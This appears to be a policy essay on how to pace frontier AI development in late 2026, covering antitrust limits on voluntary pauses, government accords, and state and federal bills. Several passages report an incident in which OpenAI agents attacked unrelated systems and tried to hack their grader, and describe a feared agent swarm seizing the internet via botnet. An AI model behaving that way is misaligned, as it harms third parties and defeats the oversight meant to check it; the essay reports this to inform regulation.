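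Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract and an independent arbitrator settles disputes. Courts rarely force a company to perform such a contract, so a developer can break it and pay the penalty. If a six-month pause would cost a company $5 billion and the penalty is $1 billion, breaking the contract is cheaper. Alaga and Schuett also doubt that developers would sign, and they are uncomfortable leaving a matter of public safety to private enforcement.

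They are more hopeful about a mutual auditor. Each developer would authorise the same organisation to test its models, warn the other developers about a failure and decide when work could restart. Every developer would face the same tests and thresholds, and an auditor with access to the models could see, at least to some extent, who had really stopped. But developers would have to trust a single auditor with decisions that might cost them billions of dollars. Each developer could hire its own auditor instead, but a company that was behind might be tempted to trigger a pause to catch up.

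In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But Alaga and Schuett don't define "sufficiently" or specify which models count as similar, and rival companies would dispute both. The scheme would also do little to control the pace of development, because a developer whose models kept passing the tests could improve them as fast as it liked, even if it was using each model to build the next.

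### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. The standard examples are agreements to fix prices or limit output. A joint pause looks very much like a limit on output, because it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

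The Supreme Court stated this rule in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on how many college football games could be televised. It declined to apply the rule to the NCAA, because teams must cooperate to have a competition, but it struck down the limits anyway after weighing their effects. AI companies would find even that exception difficult to use, since they don't need to cooperate to produce models.

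If a court did apply the rule of reason to a pause, the companies would want to argue that the pause prevented disasters. That argument might not help them, given *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' society had banned competitive bidding, and defended the ban by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good, and the engineers couldn't ask judges to decide otherwise for their profession.

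Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might treat a monitored pause triggered by a failed test more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who never bought the product. Relying on that seems optimistic. Harm to bystanders is a strong reason for Congress to pass a law, but after *Professional Engineers* it is less clear that a judge may consider it.

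Companies that agree to a pause also risk large damages if a court finds the agreement illegal. Plaintiffs who win private antitrust cases receive treble damages, three times the harm they suffered. Suppose a pause made a subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 10 million customers for a year. The harm would be $240 million and the award $720 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies. State attorneys general can sue as well, and a promise of leniency from the federal government doesn't bind them.

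### Why a pact that works looks like a conspiracy

To prove a violation of section 1, a plaintiff must first show that there was an agreement, and a company that slows down by itself hasn't made one. OpenAI promises in its charter that if a careful, "value-aligned" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other company would presumably have to consent to being assisted, and that might create an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

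Every feature that makes a pause effective also increases the developers' legal risk. Three developers might sign a contract to use no more than 20% of their compute for capabilities research, send each other monthly figures, admit inspectors and pay $1 billion if they cheat. Each would then have good reason to believe that the others will comply. But a plaintiff's lawyer could use the contract to prove that they agreed to the restriction, the monthly figures to show that they carried it out, and the penalty clause to show that they meant it. A cartel of cement producers would need much the same arrangements, because its members are also tempted to cheat. The developers could lower their legal risk by making vague public statements instead, but then none of them would know whether to believe the others.

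A shared auditor reduces the antitrust risk somewhat, since the developers sign with the auditor and not with each other. Some risk remains because one company's failed test still halts another company's work, and courts can look past separate contracts. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, each of which had its own contract with Apple.

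A statute avoids these antitrust problems. If Congress ordered every developer to stop at a certain threshold, each would be obeying the law whatever its rivals did, and there would be no agreement for a plaintiff to prove. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), when landlords argued that rent control was a form of price-fixing. The city had imposed the rents, so the landlords who charged them had not conspired. The government must set the limit itself, though, because if a law only invited developers to agree on one, their agreement would still need an antitrust exemption.

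### The lawsuit over the September statements

The legal risk became real on 18 September 2026, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this makes a subscription worth less. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs want treble damages and an injunction. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and their case uses no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

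Amodei wrote that the government should mediate between the companies, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. A day later his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs in the antitrust lawsuit use Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead as evidence of intent.

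The antitrust case looks weak. Competitors who say or even do similar things haven't necessarily agreed to anything, and the chief executives who backed Amodei didn't name a common speed. But if public statements of support are enough to bring a lawsuit, few general counsels will recommend signing a detailed contract. The plaintiffs are suing to stop a private slowdown, but say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety.

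### Guidance, a safe harbour or an exemption

Companies were asking for clearer antitrust rules well before anyone proposed pacing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the antitrust laws permit. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market, and Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may be one reason.

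The quickest fix would be new guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and have since opened a public inquiry into possible replacements. The agencies could state that they will judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. A company could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department gives its view of a specific plan. Either step would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but a state attorney general or a group of subscribers could still sue, so this fix would help least with the kind of case developers already face.

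A safe harbour would give more protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and limits damages to the actual harm, which would reduce the $720 million in the example to $240 million. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it currently doesn't protect companies that want to pause. Felstead proposes that Congress extend it to restrictions with a demonstrable link to reducing risk, under an open, time-limited process that is subject to review.

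The third possibility is an outright exemption. Congress created one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, so that companies could warn each other about cyber threats. A similar exemption for AI would let a developer tell its rivals that a model had failed a test, but it wouldn't let them agree to stop work in response. As worded, Amodei's "narrow waiver" for conversations seems to have the same limit. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

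As the headline indicates, the administration thinks the companies want to keep competitors out. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in a left-wing magazine, call the request "a ruse". Their suspicion has some precedent, since tobacco companies once sought protection from antitrust law too. A pact among today's leading companies could easily protect their lead as well as the public. That is a good reason to refuse a broad exemption, but a weaker reason to refuse one that applied only after a failed test, expired after a few months and left an outsider in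 charge.

New guidance is more likely than an exemption because the agencies can issue it without Congress, and Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024.

### Arrangements brokered by governments

The Trump administration has offered companies a way to cooperate without new legislation. On 29 September 2026 it unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and an executive order, and the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, but the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open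 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies met the government's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force or SI Force. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and Ferguson is one of three vice chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company agreed to do:

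| Promise | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | End of January 2027 |

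These dates make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing, but they aren't legally binding. The auditors have no deadline, so a company that hires one on December 31 meets its commitment even if the audit takes two years. The company only has to "aim" to hold the board meeting on time.

The accord avoids most of the antitrust problem because it doesn't restrict output. Six competitors can all hire auditors without making fewer products or delaying them, which also means they can keep every promise in the accord without slowing down. The accord could still help prepare for pacing, because an auditor who already has access to a company's systems could later measure how much compute it uses for capabilities research, if the company requested that or a law required it.

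Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States and China did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have joined both this arrangement and the American one, while Google and Meta have joined only the American one and Microsoft has joined only the Paris Call.

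Signatories of the Paris Call promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so each company can decide when testing is appropriate. The alerts resemble a step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but in that scheme developers who hear that a rival's model has failed would have to stop work on similar models. A company that receives an alert under the Paris Call may carry on as before.

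## The case for binding limits on pace

Supporters of a law think that when a developer learns of a serious danger, both it and its competitors should have to slow down. They argue that extra time is valuable now because researchers can learn a lot from current models. They say that only a rule covering every frontier developer removes the disadvantage of slowing down. They add that only a state can make companies let inspectors in.

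Amodei gave the best-known version of this argument in September 2026. In June he had asked for mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models. He thought then that more aggressive rules might be needed if AI systems became more of a threat, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he thought developers had to slow down as well.

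### What the extra time is for

Amodei judges any slowdown by what researchers would do with the time, and he thinks the 2023 letter offered no good use for it. Models that year couldn't act coherently in the world and could barely deceive anyone or break into a computer, so researchers had little misbehaviour to examine. He compares studying their alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals its developer intends) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

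Current models misbehave in ways worth studying. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei says milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In principle, researchers can recreate such a case, change how they train the model and see whether the behaviour comes back.

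He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment. But he also worries that within six to twelve months of his essay (between March and September 2027), a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. On that timeline, a law that took effect in 2028 would come too late to prevent such an attack.

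The comparison with bacteria also raises a problem for Amodei's argument. If the models of 2029 differ from today's as much as today's differ from GPT-4, what researchers learn now may not carry over. Amodei could reply that current models already deceive and cheat, which are the failures that matter most, and that researchers can practise on them. That seems right, but it is less reassuring about failures that appear only once a model understands its own training better than the researchers do.

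Extra time is also useless if companies don't use it for safety work. A developer that has to cut its capabilities research could use the freed chips to serve customers and do no more safety work than before. Becker's bill partly addresses this. Newsweek reports that it would let the state require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing resources to reducing risk.

### Why the rule has to cover every developer

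A company that holds back alone can lose much of its lead when competitors are close. In November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

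A law that makes competing developers wait equally long delays them all without changing the gaps between them. Suppose one developer finishes training a model on 1 March and its closest rival finishes an equally good one on 15 April. If only the first developer waits 75 days before using its model for research, it starts on 15 May, a month after the rival. If the law makes both wait, they start on 15 May and 29 June, and the first developer keeps its 45-day lead. Both would still lose time relative to any company the law didn't cover, such as a smaller developer below the threshold or one abroad.

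Supporters of Becker's bill say that competition now prevents even ordinary precautions. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Becker said his talks with AI companies had shown him how "terrified" they were of the risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, said at the same press conference that basic safety practices exist but companies mostly don't follow them because they "are not willing to risk falling behind". Adler was there to support the bill, and he may underrate laziness as an explanation. But if he is right, a law could do some good without slowing anyone down much, by making every company take precautions that each is now afraid to take alone.

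### Inspection that a company can't refuse

A developer will trust a common limit only if somebody checks that its rivals are keeping it. Amodei therefore proposes embedded evaluators as the first step. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank staff, and calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace.

Inspection can happen without a law, as it did when Anthropic voluntarily let evaluators in, but the company most in need of inspection is probably the least likely to volunteer. A company that invites evaluators can also decide what they inspect and whether to renew their contract, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, made a similar point in a September letter to the Senate, together with organisations including Consumer Reports and Common Cause. They welcomed the companies'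 recent promises of transparency, but wrote that these reach "only as far as tech companies will allow", and asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

Some executives now agree in public. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Amodei's November essay warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December that during 2027 governments would need to define in law how far AI development could safely go, because industry standards "aren't enough on their own".

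### Amodei's five principles

The September essay proposed three steps, which Amodei said need not happen strictly in order. Companies would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation for the United States, built on five principles.

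The first three concern what outsiders can find out, and Lifland (2026) quotes them at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A developer would have to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever it began training the model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would check whether the company's precautions were adequate and worked as described. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release, internal use or training, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

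The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei notes that AI has helped to build AI for years, in dull ways such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to allow. The line between the two is hard to draw, so he proposes a waiting period. A developer that produced a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes his description of the wait as "a control rod", after the rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away.

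Amodei's fifth principle, "pacing the frontier", is a conditional limit. The government would block the training or use of models that reached certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A developer whose safety work kept up would be delayed only by the waiting period, so Amodei's plan is milder than its title suggests.

He also wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states can go further in most areas. Unlike Sacks, he wants liability as well as regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes.

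On 7 December Amodei promised on X that Anthropic would support these five elements in state and federal legislation, though it might disagree about how to carry them out, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He was answering a critic who doubted Anthropic's record on regulation. The doubt was understandable, because the company had earlier circulated a draft bill that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged much weaker than the leading bill in Congress.

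### Five bills that would let development continue

Legislators have been drafting AI bills faster than usual, with two new federal proposals and several Californian ones appearing within about a week at the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require advanced models to be evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

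The table runs from mildest to strictest. OES is California's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires.

| Bill and sponsor | What it applies to | Strongest power over pace | Enforcement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal), Rep. Lori Trahan | Advanced models, checked by independent organisations | Block a dangerous model | New Commerce regulator | Revised bill, not law |
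| AB 1 (California), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency | OES, with state-assigned evaluators | Introduced 7 December |
| MONITOR Act (federal), Sen. Adam Schiff | Release of advanced models | Refuse approval for release | New Commerce regulator | Newly announced, not law |
| SAFE AI Act (federal), Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Frontier models, before internal or outside use | Limit growth in capabilities or in what goes into development | Commerce Department, with civil penalties | Discussion draft |
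| SB 27 (California), Sen. Josh Becker | Developers spending over $1 billion a year on frontier research | Cap research compute and delay internal use of new models | OES, with fines sought by the attorney general | Introduced 7 December |

FRONTIER, AB 1 and MONITOR let officials stop a dangerous model but don't limit the overall pace of AI development. SB 27 limits that pace directly. The SAFE AI Act would let officials stop a dangerous model or limit the overall pace.

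### Blocking a dangerous model

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of developers, because it contains no binding federal safety standards. It began in July as a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte, with Trahan among the cosponsors. That version's rules on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting varied with the size of the developer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says it was also meant to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, though he and Trahan are still talking.

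AB 1, also called the ASSURE Act, would rewrite California's SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. The bill would also count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, so before using a model, even internally, a developer would have to consider whether it might speed up AI research dangerously. California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) could order an emergency halt to the model's training, use or release. Such an order could slow a developer down, but only after officials had decided that something was wrong.

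Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model without approval, so it would have to wait even if officials had found nothing wrong with it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's present practice into law. But the approval they describe is for release, so, like the vetting in Trump's June order, it might leave the developer free to use the model in its own research.

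Powers to block dangerous models have the advantage of leaving safe ones alone. But officials have to identify which models are dangerous, and Lifland thinks the present state of risk assessment makes contested judgement calls unavoidable. He supports blocking powers anyway, because he trusts the companies' judgement even less.

They also do little about the race, because a block usually stops one company while its competitors carry on. Suppose two developers have similar models, and the one with the better safety team finds a serious flaw and reports it. Officials suspend its model, and the other developer, which hasn't looked as hard, gains two months. Unless evaluators test both models equally well, a careful developer would have a reason to look less hard for flaws. Such a law could punish recklessness, but it might not convince developers that they could safely slow down.

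### Limiting speed

The SAFE AI Act is the first federal bill to address the pace of AI development itself, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require a company to state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or bounds on what goes into developing models. It could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

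The bill sets no limit itself, so its effect would depend on who ran the agency. An administration that disliked regulation could leave the power unused, while one worried about AI could impose something close to a pause.

The sponsors stress accountability as much as speed. "No industry gets to police itself," Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Under that rule, OpenAI would presumably have been liable for what its agents did to Hugging Face. Maloy is a Republican, which makes this the only one of the three federal bills with formal support from both parties.

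The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it is signed, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. If the president signed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, a year after the end of the period in which Amodei thinks a dangerous swarm could become possible.

SB 27 would start much sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project, one of its sponsoring organisations, describe it in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. The bill covers "very large" developers, those that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, counting compute and staff.

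From 1 April 2027, such a developer could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank. If a developer now uses 60% of its compute this way and the state sets the cap at 40%, its research compute would fall by a third. If its total compute doubled every year, its research compute would return to its old level in about seven months, though it would still be a third below what it would have been without the cap. A fixed percentage therefore slows a growing company but doesn't stop its research compute from growing, and the state might have to keep lowering the figure to get the pace it wanted.

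The other limit, which also starts in April, is a deployment lag. For a period after last changing a frontier model's weights, the developer could go on training and evaluating the model, sell access to customers, and use it for safety and security work. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs and trains new models. The length of this period is also blank, and Amodei's 60 to 90 days would fit here. Customers wouldn't have to wait for access, which removes one of the usual complaints about slowing AI down.

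Lifland and colleagues think the two limits complement each other. The compute cap would slow research immediately, while people still do much of it. The lag would matter more once AI systems did most of the research, since each new model would otherwise start building the next as soon as it was ready. Amodei seems less keen on caps. His principles include the lag but otherwise rely on blocking rather than a compute cap, so his promise to support the five elements doesn't commit him to all of SB 27.

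In July 2027 OES would gain powers to limit the rate of progress in other ways and to set a minimum for safety work. Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute. Independent verification of those reports would begin only on 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the cap, so until then the state would largely have to trust what the companies reported.

The attorney general could ask a court to order compliance and impose fines. The maximum fine per violation per day is $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, and that percentage is also blank. At $1 million a day, a year-long violation would cost $365 million, which a company expecting to gain billions from ignoring the cap might choose to pay. If the percentage were 1%, a company with sales of $50 billion would owe $500 million for a single day.

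### The chances of passage

SB 27 probably has a better chance of becoming law than any federal limit on pace, partly because of its backers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is sponsoring both SB 27 and AB 1, and Mowshowitz notes that Bonta's department sponsors only a handful of bills a year. *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (Focal News, 2026) reports that both the outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, have expressed support for new measures. That support is weaker than a promise to sign SB 27, and Newsom vetoed an important AI safety bill two years ago.

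The April date is harder to meet. A California bill normally takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes. To start in April 2027, SB 27 would have to pass as an urgency measure, with two thirds of the votes in each house, within three months of 4 January, when the session starts in earnest. A later start seems much more likely.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton reports that their leaders want a bill on AI and could push one through, but that the White House may not welcome it. The federal bills would leave SB 27 in force if they passed, but the draft Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws, might not.

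Several people at the companies concerned support the Californian bills. Mowshowitz lists Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hopes that Google will back the bills. The commentator known as Roon liked AB 1 but had mixed feelings about SB 27, because he doubted that a cap on a fraction of compute was the right measure. Mowshowitz says he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year ago, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now accepts that risk because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

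### A moratorium and a ban

Two other proposals would stop some kinds of development. California's SB 11 would impose what Mowshowitz calls an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) is presumably referring to SB 11 when it describes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, part of a package that legislators announced on 7 December. The bill's effect would depend heavily on how it defines self-improvement. It might stop nothing yet if the definition covers only AI that builds its successor unaided, but it would reach most of the leading developers' daily work if the definition includes AI that helps with AI research.

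Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), objects that the ban would cover systems people already use. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

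### Why some supporters want a halt

Many people who want government intervention think limiting the pace of AI development is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver has to stop. In September he likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. After the November essay, in which Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period of its own, he decided 85 would have been more accurate.

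A longer gap between models gives developers more chances to recognise a dangerous one before it does serious harm, but if they can't recognise it in time, a slower pace mostly postpones the harm. Amodei's case for pacing therefore assumes that the warning signs will be visible. The Hugging Face incident gives that assumption some support, because investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents had done, though only after the agents had broken into another company.

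The proposed waits would also gain much less time than Amodei says he wants. Using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate, Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one year, the lower end of Amodei's "year or two", would take a wait of nearly six months. His plan would let an agency extend the wait that far, so this part of the disagreement is about the length of the wait, and a legislator could settle it by writing a longer one into the law.

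Lifland disagrees more fundamentally. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI systems helped with the safety research. He doesn't believe the United States is that many years ahead of China, so he wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists a mandatory temporary pause as the first of four options, because it is the simplest and the government could order it with almost no preparation.

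Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects it to bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop building it if it no longer believed this, but that leaves the decision with Anthropic. He and Lifland disagree most on how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra work could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland doubts that would be nearly enough. Neither has much evidence, because nobody has yet aligned a system more capable than the people studying it.

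People who want a halt may still support the milder bills. Lifland and colleagues say it would be great for the world if SB 27 passed, although they worry that it would slow development too little and too late. One of them gives AI a 50% chance of matching the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the first limits are due to start, and the others give it the same chance by later that year. Their optimistic guess is that the bill could gain about a year, which they would want governments to use to arrange a longer slowdown.

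## The case against legal limits on pace

Opponents of SB 27 would count the year its supporters hope to gain as lost. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop AI "as fast as we can", though without releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

Some opponents object to any slowdown, and others only to one that the government imposes. Politicians often combine the two objections. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that "if they want to slow it down, they should". He then warned that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, as Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). If he is right about China, the country would also lose its edge through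 a voluntary slowdown of the same length.

### The cost of waiting

If better AI would cure diseases and make people richer, slowing its development delays both. This is true whether a law requires the slowdown or a company chooses it, because the delay is equally bad for a patient waiting for a drug.

The loss of life from a delay would be largest if superintelligence prevented all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, starting the day it arrived. That assumption is deliberately extreme. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day waiting period would postpone superintelligence by 126 days. About 21 million people would die in that time, or roughly 0.25% of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, the wait would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.25 percentage points. A one-year delay would have to lower it by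 about 0.7 points.

The actual loss would be smaller. A drug needs trials and factories however quickly an AI system designs it, and SB 27 would let companies keep selling the models they have, so patients would miss only the improvements newer models would bring. But a less deadly catastrophe is a weaker reason to wait. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, the 60-day wait would have to lower its probability by 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% can accept the whole objection and still favour a wait of a few months, provided researchers use the time well. At a risk of one in ten thousand, a wait would make sense only if the expected benefits of AI were far smaller.

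The economic cost is harder to estimate. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November elections. Investors were partly afraid that Congress would slow AI development, but they also doubted that spending on AI would pay off, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026). Share prices are also a poor measure of the cost to the public because they reflect expected profits, and a law that made companies pay for the damage they do could lower profits while leaving the public better off.

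### Whether the danger is overstated

President Trump told reporters on 13 September that "negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers of AI and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On social media he called the issue a "hoax". He gave no reason to think the models were safer than their developers had said. But he has acted less dismissively than he talks. He ordered the vetting of advanced models in June and unveiled the White House accord two weeks after these remarks.

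Huang considers it irresponsible and unscientific to predict that AI could destroy humanity within a few years, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*. He puts the risk that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero. But Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that weeks earlier he had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. That remark suggests he doesn't object to a company slowing down because it is worried.

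Nobody can measure the probability of something that has never happened, so Huang's estimate of zero is as hard to support as anyone else's 10%. His estimate also covers only the end of the world, and only until 2030. A swarm of AI agents that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage in 2027, as Amodei fears, would not prove him wrong. Huang also sells chips, and a cap on research compute might reduce demand for them.

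David Sacks wrote to Altman and Amodei, "I don't see what you see in the lab," and added that he would support their decision to slow down if the unreleased models were scary enough. He doubted that their motives were purely altruistic, because they could face enormous product liability claims after a serious cyberattack. But if government advisers can't see what is in the lab, they can't tell whether a company that keeps going at full speed is being reasonable, which is a good argument for inspection.

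### Vague terms and existing laws

*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) raises a more practical objection, that legislators have to define recursive self-improvement before they can pause it. Lorica, who writes about AI at Gradient Flow, thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely and is wary of new regulation.

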